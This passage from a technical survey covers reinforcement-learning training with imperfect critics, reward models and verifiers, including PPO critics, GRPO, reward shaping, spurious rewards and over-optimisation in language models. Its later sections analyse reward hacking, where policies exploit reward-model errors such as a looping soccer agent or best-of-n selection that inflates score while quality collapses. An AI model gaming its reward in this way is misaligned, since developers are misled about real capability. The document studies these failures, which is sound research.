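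Fujimoto and colleagues then trained critics to evaluate expert policies for simulated robots. One method, Bellman residual minimisation, adjusts the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation to make them agree. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, holds the right-hand side fixed for a while and adjusts only the left. Here are the results for the humanoid. The value error is a percentage of the average true value, and the Bellman error is a mean square. The noise level measures how far the policy that gathered the data strayed from the expert.

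| Data | Method | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the expert itself | Residual minimisation | 1.11 | 6% |
| From the expert itself | Fitted Q-evaluation | 45.58 | 2% |
| Noise level 0.1 | Residual minimisation | 0.53 | 69% |
| Noise level 0.1 | Fitted Q-evaluation | 137.83 | 3% |
| Noise level 0.5 | Residual minimisation | 0.07 | 63% |
| Noise level 0.5 | Fitted Q-evaluation | 483.69 | 10% |

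In every pair, the method with the lower Bellman error has the less accurate critic. Residual minimisation can lower its loss by changing the estimates for actions that the data doesn't cover, and nothing in the data corrects those estimates.

A lower Bellman error went with a lower value error when the data came from the policy being evaluated and the critics being compared were trained by the same method. An engineer can use the Bellman error to follow one training run under those conditions, but not to confirm that a critic is accurate or to choose between methods.

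### Language models on mathematics problems

Critics for language models often learn to predict the final reward directly. Their training target then contains no estimates, so cancelling errors can't explain their mistakes.

Kazemnejad and colleagues give the most detailed picture of these mistakes. They tested whether the critic of their seven-billion-parameter model could pick the best next step, and also compared its predictions with estimates of the true values based on 256 completions. They called a prediction accurate if it was within 0.05 of the estimate. The share of accurate predictions started low and gradually rose to 65%. The critic often made large errors, giving high values to steps from which the model almost never succeeded and low values to steps from which it nearly always did.

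Most steps must have had true values close to 0 or 1, where an accurate prediction should be easier. The researchers also tested averages of a few fresh completions, nine by default, and these were accurate 70–90% of the time. Nine completions can't give an average within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. The 0.05 margin is strict for steps with a true value of 0.5. An average of 256 completions has a standard error of about 0.03 there, so even a perfect critic would miss about one time in nine.

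These are the same critics that explained 70–90% of the variance in returns and yet picked the best of five possible next steps at close to the rate of chance, which is 20%. To see how both can be true, start from the definition of explained variance, where $R$ is the final reward and $\hat V$ the prediction:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - \hat V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Suppose a model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic identifies the kind of problem and outputs 0.95 or 0.05 at every step. The variance of the reward is 0.25, and the variance left after subtracting the prediction is $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$, so the explained variance is 0.81. But this critic gives all five candidate steps the same value, so it can pick the best one only by chance.

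In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared critics' estimates with the results of repeated completions from 19 intermediate points in each of 64 responses. The model's chance of success often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's estimate stayed nearly flat and sometimes moved the wrong way. As training went on, the critic got better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones, but a shrinking share of the variation in its predictions came from differences within a response. The researchers call this value flattening. They also found it in FrozenLake, a small maze game where they could compare the critic with the true values directly, and the flattening got worse as they enlarged the maze.

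Critics do learn more than one number per problem, though. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that explained variance closely tracked how well a critic ranked different attempts at the same problem, with a correlation of 0.98 across nine checkpoints. After 200 training steps, the critic could already rank attempts, but its outputs didn't yet work as probabilities. Explained variance may therefore be a decent guide to whether a critic can rank whole attempts, but of little use for judging whether it can rank possible next steps.

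Li and colleagues trace part of the flattening to the critic's loss. Every position in a response gets the same target, the final reward $R$. If $v_t$ is the prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ is the average prediction over the response, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2.$$

The last term penalises any variation within the response. Suppose a response has four steps with true success chances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and turns out to be correct. A critic that predicts these chances exactly has a loss of 0.325, while one that predicts 0.55 at every step has a loss of 0.2025.

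This can't be the whole explanation. Most responses that start with a 0.2 chance of success fail, and the flat critic's overestimates raise its loss on those responses. The true values still give the lowest average loss over all responses, so the penalty can cause errors only in a critic with limited data or limited ability to distinguish states. Li and colleagues point to a second cause that is consistent with this. Neighbouring states in a text differ by one token, so they produce nearly the same update to the critic, and thousands of such updates push their values together.

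The proposed remedy applies the critic's loss at only three points, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through a response, with a fourth near the end of long responses. It leaves the policy's objective unchanged. The critic's error in tracking changes within a response fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at those three points, respectively. The average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6% to 45.6% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an eight-billion-parameter model. When the three points were chosen at random instead, the smaller model scored 36.6%, slightly below ordinary PPO.

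The critic in these experiments served only as a baseline, and errors in a baseline cancel on average, so it's a little surprising that the policy improved this much. Li and colleagues note that the errors don't cancel within a single batch. PPO also reuses each batch for several updates, and it ignores further changes to an action's probability once that probability has moved too far in the direction the advantage favours. An error that flips the sign of an advantage can therefore change which updates take effect.

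### Better values, better policies

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested how much the critic matters by removing it. Their method, VinePPO, returns to intermediate points of a solution, samples nine completions from each, and uses their average result as that point's value. They kept everything else the same as in PPO, including settings they had tuned for PPO.

VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer updates with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 2.8 times fewer with a 7-billion-parameter model. The extra sampling made each update take longer, up to five times longer for the small model, but VinePPO still reached that accuracy 3 times faster with the small model and 1.5 times faster with the large one. Its accuracy also rose as the number of completions per point increased from one to three to nine. The PPO agents therefore succeeded with a poor critic, but they trained more slowly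 and ended up less accurate.

Experiments on simulated robots provide similar evidence. PPO usually beats the basic actor-critic method, and the common explanation is its trust region, the limit on how far an update can move the policy. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, found that standard PPO regularly exceeded this limit, while a version that stayed within it did worse. They also noted that PPO, with its default settings, updates the critic 320 times for each batch of experience, while the basic method updates it once.

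Wang and colleagues therefore kept the basic method and increased only the number of critic updates per batch. With 50 or more updates, the method matched PPO on three robots and beat it on the two most complex ones. The critic's average error at the start of an episode also shrank until it fluctuated around zero. They conclude that accurate value estimates matter more than trust regions.

The experiment supports the researchers' conclusion fairly well, but it has gaps. The basic method had a higher learning rate than PPO on four of the five robots. The researchers measured the critic's error only at starting states, where estimates that are too high or too low do no harm on average, so it isn't clear which part of the improvement in accuracy helped the policy. They decline to extend the conclusion to language models.

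In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) improved the critic used to train language models by giving it information the policy couldn't see, such as the solved grid of a Sudoku puzzle. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as the extra information doesn't depend on the token the policy has just chosen. The better-informed critic led to higher rewards than an ordinary one in all four comparisons. The gain was largest for Sudoku, where explained variance also rose most. The critic was again only a baseline, so the whole improvement came from less noisy updates. The models had only four billion parameters, and each result rests on two or three runs.

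This is consistent with the finding that agents can learn with a critic that is off by half, because a policy can improve with a poor critic and still improve faster or further with a better one.

### When a wrong critic ruins the policy

Some critics are wrong in a way that stops learning. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. It had already learned to write a long chain of thought, the reasoning before its final answer. Under ordinary PPO, its responses quickly became much shorter, and it ended up solving 5.6% of problems from a demanding high-school competition. The same model trained without a critic solved 35.8%.

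The researchers identified two faults. One came from starting the critic as a copy of a reward model, which tends to give lower scores to text that is far from complete. The critic's estimates therefore rose steadily as a response grew, which made each temporal-difference error too high. Because these errors were added together, the earliest tokens got the largest advantages.

Yuan and colleagues argue that this made the model favour early tokens and so write short responses. But an excess shared by every action in a state would cancel on average. More likely, the responses were short because this critic's values for unfinished text were too low, which made stopping look better than it was.

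The other fault was in the critic's training target. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight of the final reward shrinks by 5% for each token between the state and the reward. The weight is 0.6% a hundred tokens back and almost zero a thousand tokens back. Early in a long response, the critic therefore learned almost entirely from its own later estimates.

To correct both faults, Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic for 100 steps with the policy frozen, and they set $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's target while keeping a lower value for the policy's advantages. The score rose to 41.9%, higher than in the run without a critic. Pretraining the critic for only 50 steps gave clearly worse results, although its loss had already fallen steeply by then. They think the critic first learns the right range of values and only later learns which tokens help.

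Random errors in a critic can also do damage if they are larger than the advantages. *LightningRL* (2026), which studies models that generate several tokens at once, conjectures that such errors frequently flipped the sign of the advantage, so that training penalised good choices. Nobody has yet tested this systematically.

Despite these failures, three of these groups got better results when they set $\lambda$ slightly below 1 for the policy's advantages than when they set it to 1, which relies on the critic as little as possible. Yuan and colleagues' corrected method scored 41.9% with $\lambda = 0.99$, 34.3% with 0.9 and 29.4% with 1. Wang and colleagues found that PPO lost more than 40% of its reward on two robots when they raised $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 1. Venkatraman and colleagues saw clear gains from $\lambda \approx 0.9999$, which still gives the first token of an 8,192-token response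 about 40% of the final reward's weight. In each case, the lower value seems to have helped because the noise it removed was more harmful than the small bias it let in from an imperfect critic.

### Training without a learned critic

Many developers responded to these problems by dropping the critic. The two best-known methods, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), sample several responses to the same prompt and judge each one against the others.

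For a group of $K$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the advantages are

$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j, \qquad A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j} R_j.$$

Suppose three of eight responses are correct. Under RLOO, a correct response has an advantage of $1 - 2/7 \approx 0.71$ and an incorrect one has $0 - 3/7 \approx -0.43$. GRPO subtracts the average reward of all eight responses, which gives 0.625 and −0.375. That average includes the response's own reward, which breaks the rule that a baseline mustn't depend on the action, but this only multiplies every advantage by $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of responses. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual form of GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether the token was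 part of the key insight or of a mistake that the model later corrected.

These methods show that a language model can learn without estimating how its chances of success change within a response. They still use a value estimate, because the group average estimates the value of the prompt, the first state of the episode, by sampling instead of with a trained network. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the average of the other seven responses in a group of eight estimates this value with a standard error of 0.19. That is imprecise, but it has no systematic bias and doesn't become outdated as the policy changes.

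Sampling like this suits language models because they can easily restart from the same prompt, while a robot usually can't return to exactly the same state. Memory use also played a part in the change. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that the critic is typically another full-sized language model that doubles the memory needed. Developers would have had a reason to drop it even if its estimates had been good.

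Comparisons that favoured critic-free methods often used critics with fixable faults. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, GRPO beat ordinary PPO but lost to PPO with a corrected critic. Li and colleagues found the same order with a four-billion-parameter model, where GRPO scored 39.3%, above ordinary PPO but below PPO with a less flattened critic. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) concludes that critics for language models may fail because of how developers build and train them, and that learning values for individual tokens may suit these models after all.

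Whether a learned critic beats a group average seems to depend on the task. In experiments by Venkatraman and colleagues, an ordinary critic beat the average on a mix of short reasoning puzzles, but did slightly worse on tasks that involve predicting the inputs and outputs of programs, and much worse on Sudoku. They then tried a weighted mix of the two baselines. The weight on the critic starts at zero, and after each batch the algorithm moves it towards the value that would have best predicted that batch's rewards.

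The mix beat the ordinary critic on every task. The weight on the critic ended up highest for Sudoku, even though the critic alone had done worst on that task. The researchers guess that the Sudoku critic eventually became good, but only after its early errors had set the policy back. If that's right, testing a critic at the end of training can be a misleading way to judge how much harm its errors did.

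### Errors that the policy seeks out

The agents discussed so far used their critics only to adjust a separate policy. A Q-learning agent chooses actions directly from its value estimates, so it tends to pick actions whose values it overestimates.

Suppose three actions all have a true value of 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The errors average zero, so the critic has no bias for any single action. But the highest of the three estimates is +1 unless all three are −1, which happens one time in eight. On average, the highest estimate is $7/8 - 1/8 = 0.75$. This average rises with the number of actions, reaching about 0.998 with ten, because it becomes more likely that at least one action is overestimated.

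Q-learning also uses the highest estimate in the next state in its training target, so the excess spreads to earlier states. If every state has three such actions and new errors of the same size keep arising, the average excess $b$ settles where $b = \gamma(b + 0.75)$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, errors of size 1 lead to an average excess of about 74.

The standard way to reduce this overestimation is double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010. Wang and colleagues describe it as one of the key parts of later algorithms such as TD3 and SAC, which are widely used for simulated robots. The agent keeps two sets of estimates, picks the best action according to one, and takes that action's value from the other. If the two sets have independent errors, the second doesn't tend to overestimate the action the first one picked. In the example, the average excess falls from 0.75 to zero. In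 practice, the two sets learn from overlapping experience, so their errors are rarely independent and some of the excess can remain.

Overestimation changes the agent's choices only when the critic overrates some actions more than others. An agent that learns by acting will try the overrated action and lower its estimate. If the agent instead learns from a fixed set of recordings that doesn't include the action, the estimate can stay too high, and the agent will choose that action every time.

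## Training on a reward model that is wrong

A policy trained on a reward model is in a similar position to an agent that learns from fixed recordings. Even if the policy gathers new experience, the same reward model scores it, so the model's mistakes can last throughout training. Some of these mistakes don't affect what the policy learns, and a few speed up its learning.

### Different rewards that rank policies alike

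Designers can change the reward on every transition without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell described the main way to do this in 1999. It is potential-based shaping, the same change to the reward that Schulman and colleagues used to interpret a critic's errors. With a potential $\Phi$, the reward $R$ becomes

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that after $T$ steps the added terms cancel except for $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1, and $\Phi$ is bounded, the first term goes to zero. The second depends only on the starting state, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this preserves the order of all policies, including the bad ones.

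For example, suppose an agent can go from the start to the end through $X$ or through $Y$, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The potentials are 20 at the start, −10 at $X$, 30 at $Y$ and 0 at the end.

| Route | Original rewards | Original return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through $X$ | 0, then 10 | 9 | −29, then 20 | −11 |
| Through $Y$ | 5, then 2 | 6.8 | 12, then −28 | −13.2 |

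All four rewards are different, and the step to $X$ now looks terrible beside the step to $Y$. But the route through $X$ is still better by 2.2. (In episodes that do end, the potential at the end has to be zero, or at least the same for every ending that the agent can reach at a given time. Otherwise the shaping would favour some endings over others.)

The bonus for touching the ball, which led the soccer agent to touch and release it forever, does not have this form. A shaped version would set the potential to 1 while the agent has the ball and 0 otherwise. Gaining the ball then gives 0.9, and losing it one step later gives −1, discounted to −0.9, so the loop earns nothing in total. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps around a loop can still give a positive reward, but no policy can raise its return by going round. The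 paper also restates the converse from 1999, that apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor or adding a constant, potential-based shaping is the only change to the rewards of transitions that is safe in every environment.

Under the shaped reward, the optimal $Q$ values are lower by exactly $\Phi(s)$. A critic that is perfect for one reward is therefore badly wrong for the other, but it ranks the actions in each state correctly for both. An observer who sees only optimal behaviour in this environment could not tell which of the two rewards the agent had.

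For a language model that gets one score per response, shaping amounts to adding a number that depends only on the prompt. A reward model that scores every answer to a hard question 5 points too low is harmless in this sense, even though comparing its raw scores with the intended ones would show a large error.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Two rewards with the same best policy can differ in how quickly training reaches it, and training often stops long before then. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) therefore sort reward errors by how they affect the path of training. They ask how fast the intended reward rises when policy gradient maximises the reward model's score instead.

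In the simplest version of their analysis, the policy gives each possible output its own logit, and the logit of output $y$ grows at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $r(y)$ is the output's score and $\bar r$ is the policy's average score. The factor $\pi(y)$ means that a common output with a decent score can grow much faster than a rare output with an excellent one. Suppose there are three outputs, and compare the true reward with an altered one that wrongly gives the mediocre output the lowest score.

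| | Best | Mediocre | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| True reward (average −0.08) | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Advantage | 1.08 | 0.88 | −0.92 |
| Growth of logit | 0.0108 | 0.44 | −0.4508 |
| Altered reward (average −0.98) | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage | 1.98 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Growth of logit | 0.0198 | −0.01 | −0.0098 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre output's logit grows about 40 times as fast as the best one's. Probabilities must add up to 1, so as the mediocre output becomes more likely, the best output becomes less likely even though its logit is rising. In an approximate solution of the equations from this starting point, the best output's probability falls to about 0.0003 before it recovers, and it takes roughly 20,000 units of training time to reach 90%, compared with about 40 under the altered reward.

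Shang and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. Scoring a mediocre output too low therefore helps when the policy produces that output more often than the best one.

They count two kinds of error as benign. The first is a wrong score below the policy's initial average. An output with such a score generally won't gain probability, so the error is benign unless that output is actually the best one. The second is a wrong score for an output that the policy almost never produces. The theorem for this second kind is demanding, because the maximum probability it allows for such an output shrinks exponentially with training time. If the outputs' feature vectors have length 1, each additional unit of time makes this maximum $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times smaller.

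A familiar harmful error is giving a bad output a top score, which can lead to reward hacking. Giving a bad output a middling score can also do harm. If the policy often produces that output at the start of training, it can stall on it just as it stalls on a mediocre output.

The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and infinitely small steps. It also assumes the logits are linear in fixed features of the outputs, and in the worked example different outputs have unrelated features. If the best and mediocre outputs have similar features, raising the logit of one also raises the logit of the other, and the mediocre output may not cause a delay. If their features point in opposite directions, the delay is longer and the policy may never reach the best output.

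Shang and colleagues found a similar effect in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They trained it to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only if the response satisfied both. When the model started out much better at one constraint, the half points could lead it to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. In some other runs, the half points worked and the stricter reward failed. We would expect this if the model almost never satisfied both constraints by chance, because it would then almost never earn a point to learn from. So the same reward error can help one policy and harm another, and a designer can't tell which it will do without knowing what the policy already does.

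### Accurate reward models and good policies

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, or how often it gives the highest score to the response people prefer. If errors differ this much in their effects, ranking accuracy should be a poor guide to how well a policy will learn.

To test this, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of one to three billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, three times per pair. Nobody has access to the intended reward for open-ended chat, so they used another reward model, kept out of training, as the ground truth. For each language model, they ranked the 13 reward models once by accuracy and once by how much training on them improved the ground truth score, and computed the correlation between the two rankings.

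They also tried a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse responses score below the policy's average. This usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but every correlation was below 0.4, and some were negative. Weighting the examples by how likely the policy was to produce them did not consistently help. Results were similar when a GPT model judged the trained policies, so the stand-in for the ground truth is less likely to explain the low correlations.

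A developer who picked the most accurate of these thirteen reward models could easily have missed the one that trained the best policy. But thirteen models are too few to show that accuracy is irrelevant, because a measured correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8.

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 (as Shang and colleagues recount) that policy gradient makes little progress when a reward model gives the policy's outputs nearly equal scores. In the example above, scores of 0.01, 0.008 and −0.01 would rank the three outputs perfectly, but every logit would move a hundred times more slowly. GRPO would undo this shrinkage because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores, but it would also magnify any noise in them.

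### Verifiers that make random mistakes

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that compares an answer with a reference or runs tests on the code. Verifiers make mistakes too. A test suite may miss a bug, and a checker may reject a correct answer because of its format.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when a policy can learn from such a verifier. Let TPR be the share of correct answers that it accepts and FPR the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. A correct answer then earns TPR on average and an incorrect one earns FPR, so the advantage of being correct is proportional to

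$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}.$$

If $J$ is positive, the average reward is the true reward scaled down plus a constant, so it ranks policies in the same order. A verifier that accepts 70% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones is almost useless for marking an exam, yet under this model a policy trained on it eventually becomes as accurate as one trained on perfect rewards, though it takes longer. If the two rates are swapped, training drives accuracy towards zero, and if $J = 0$, the policy only drifts.

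Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a three-billion-parameter model learning to write Python. The model's accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when $J$ was negative.

The result depends on the mistakes being random, but real verifiers tend to make the same mistake every time. If the reference answer to a question is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer to that question and accepts one particular incorrect answer. For that question $J$ is negative, however good the verifier is on average, and training on more samples will only reinforce the incorrect answer.

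*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) measures how much such mistakes reduce accuracy. When 10% of the reference answers in a mathematics dataset were wrong, a seven-billion-parameter model ended up 1.5% less accurate. When half of the answers were wrong, several algorithms designed to handle noise did no better than ordinary GRPO. Zhu and Kang also corrected 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found errors in 62% of them. Five models were 5–12% less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones, a surprisingly small loss given that most of the originals contained errors.

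### Gains from random and incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that a policy can learn from a random reward, even though such a reward has $J = 0$ and should teach it nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with GRPO under five different rewards and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model solved 49.4% before training.

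| Reward | What earns a point | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | A correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | The toss of a coin | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so if most of the randomly rewarded answers were correct, most of the penalised answers would have been correct too. The correctness of the rewarded answers therefore doesn't explain the result.

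Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to something the model already did. Before training, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its responses, although it couldn't run the code. It solved 60.9% of the problems when it wrote code and did much worse when it didn't. Training raised the share of responses with code to more than 90%, even when the reward was random. Making the model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama and OLMo models, which mostly didn't improve or got worse when trained on random or incorrect rewards.

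This explains what the policy learned, but not how it could have learned it from random rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute that to clipping, the rule in PPO and GRPO that stops an update from raising a token's probability by more than, say, 20%. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the limit at 0.12. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which it can never reach because probabilities can't exceed 1. Random updates therefore tend to favour whatever the model already does most often. Without clipping, the steady improvement disappeared, and performance in separate runs rose or fell by chance.

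Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. They also calculated that the clipped part of the update is at least 17 times smaller than the rest. That comparison is not decisive, because only the larger part necessarily averages zero under random rewards.

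Other researchers doubted that there was much gain to explain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt gets from the model without that training, and that many reported gains are measured from a baseline that is too low. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the test problems were in the Qwen model's training data. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The Qwen model's rate was zero on a benchmark published after the model was released.

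Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these, only the correct reward led to steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model. This isn't a perfect test of memorisation, because the new task differs from competition mathematics in other ways, but Shao and colleagues' own results also suggest memorisation. On the 2025 edition of a competition, held after the model's training data ended, the weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies the layers in which, on its account, spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recall.

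Contamination probably doesn't explain all the gains from random rewards. Chen and colleagues saw similar gains in a version of Llama that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, but none in a smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen model. They propose that stronger models gain because random rewards misdirect less of their training signal. But in their formula, the expected loss of signal equals the entire signal that a correct reward would have given. Their proposal may explain why random rewards damage strong models less, but it can't explain why a model improves.

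Zhu and Kang rechecked the "incorrect" answers that Shao and colleagues had used and found that about 16% were correct, often because a problem had several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. A model trained on the remaining incorrect answers was 9% less accurate on MATH-500 than one trained on clean data, and about as accurate as one rewarded only for its format. When allowed several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. Training with random numbers as the reference answers made the model less accurate than it was before training.

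In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without reflecting a real improvement in capability. The policy scored much better under a worthless reward, but this was possible because the useful behaviour was already common before training.

### When the data makes up for the reward

Simulated robots provide a second case of success with a useless reward, and here the explanation is clearer. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents only on fixed recordings, after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On a one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling, these agents often did better than the policy that had made the recordings, and in a few cases better than agents trained on the true reward.

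Many algorithms use pessimism, the assumption that anything outside the data is bad, to protect such agents from overrated actions. In the hopping task, the recordings stop when the robot falls, so a fall takes the robot into states outside the data.

Suppose, for illustration, that $\gamma = 0.9$ and the algorithm assigns a value of −100 to everything outside the data, including falls. With zero rewards, staying upright forever is worth 0, while falling at the next step is worth $0.9 \times (-100) = -90$. With inverted rewards of −1 for every good step, staying upright is worth −10 and falling is worth −91. The agent stays upright in both cases. The reward has almost no influence because pessimism about what lies outside the data already makes falling worth much less than staying upright.

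Li and colleagues proved a general version of this. A sufficiently pessimistic agent finds a nearly optimal policy if the reward is correct or if every policy that stays inside the data is good. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, and both the successes and the failures fit the theory. The recordings of another simulated robot, the half-cheetah, all had the same length, so staying inside the data was no sign of quality. On most of its datasets, agents with wrong rewards did no better than agents that imitated the recordings. Wrong rewards also did more harm when the recordings came from many different policies, because there were then many ways, good and bad, to stay inside the data. Collecting more varied data can therefore make an agent more dependent on an accurate reward.

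The protection also disappears when the agent explores for itself, because it can then reach outcomes that are not in the recordings. Li and colleagues caution that even the right reward may not produce a good policy if the recordings favour bad behaviour.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

In all these cases, the policy stayed near good behaviour because of its existing tendencies, the data, or training that stopped in time, not because of the reward. A policy optimised harder against the reward model can move beyond these limits, and then it tends to produce outputs that the reward model overrates.

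Suppose the true quality of responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a reward model's score matches it exactly for all but one response in 10,000, which is worthless but scores 1.5. The model ranks two random responses correctly 99.98% of the time. Now suppose a system draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Responses drawn | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
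| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 1.32 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 1.50 | 0.00 |

Selecting from more draws gives better responses up to about a hundred draws. Beyond that, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses collapses, which is called over-optimisation. The reward model is the same in every row, and only the number of draws changes.

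The example also shows why a good test result offers little protection against a bad policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues state in the title of their 2025 paper that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. Training error is an average over the data that the reward model was trained on. Optimisation moves the policy away from that data and towards whatever the reward model scores highest, so an error that contributed almost nothing to the average can determine most of what the policy does.

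Policy gradient reaches such errors more gradually. An output with a probability of one in 10,000 has almost no effect on early updates, so Shang and colleagues call an error in its score benign. But if that score is the highest, the output's logit keeps growing, and the growth accelerates as the output becomes more common. In the simplest case, with exact gradients and one other output, the time until it dominates is roughly inversely proportional to its initial probability. An error that is benign early in training can therefore ruin the policy if training continues long enough. A more capable policy may also start out more likely to produce an output that exploits the error.

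Developers commonly slow this down with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If the flawed response scores 1.5 and all the others score 1, it gets more than half of the probability once $\beta$ falls below $0.5/\ln(10{,}000)$, or about 0.054. A stronger penalty keeps that response rare but also holds back real improvements, because the formula treats deserved and undeserved high scores the same way.

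To detect over-optimisation, researchers need to score the same outputs with something better than the reward model being optimised. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how over-optimisation scales, and experiments in this line of work, including Shang and colleagues', use a separate reward model as the ground truth. Tasks with correct answers allow a more direct comparison. Zhu and Kang found that their model collected 149% more reward on average with wrong reference answers than with clean data, but became less accurate, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought the run with wrong answers was going better. The wrong answers had come from the same base model, which made them easy for it to reproduce.

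## Planning with an inaccurate model of the environment

A policy trained on a reward model tends to find the outputs that the reward model overrates. An agent that plans with a learned dynamics model runs a similar risk, because it searches for the actions with the best predicted consequences, and some of those predictions are wrong. Yet such agents have reached superhuman strength at Go with models whose predictions diverge from the real game after a few simulated moves.

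### Fit, plan, act, refit

Model-based agents usually learn in a loop.

1. The agent acts, at first more or less at random, and records each state, action and next state.
2. It trains a dynamics model on these records to predict the next state.
3. It uses the model for decision-time planning, taking the first action of the sequence with the highest total predicted reward and then planning again.
4. It adds the new records to the old ones and trains the model again.

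Planning again after every action protects the agent from many of the model's errors. If the model predicts that a robot will be two centimetres further left than it ends up, the next plan starts from the real position, so the error doesn't build up from one action to the next. It can still build up within a plan, where each prediction starts from the previous one.

Steps 2 and 3 have different objectives:

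$$\text{model:}\ \max_\theta \sum_i \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad\qquad \text{planner:}\ \max_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i,a_i)$$

The first is the log-likelihood, which is high when the model gave a high probability to what actually happened. It doesn't include reward, and it weights every recorded step equally, even though the planner's result may depend on very few steps.

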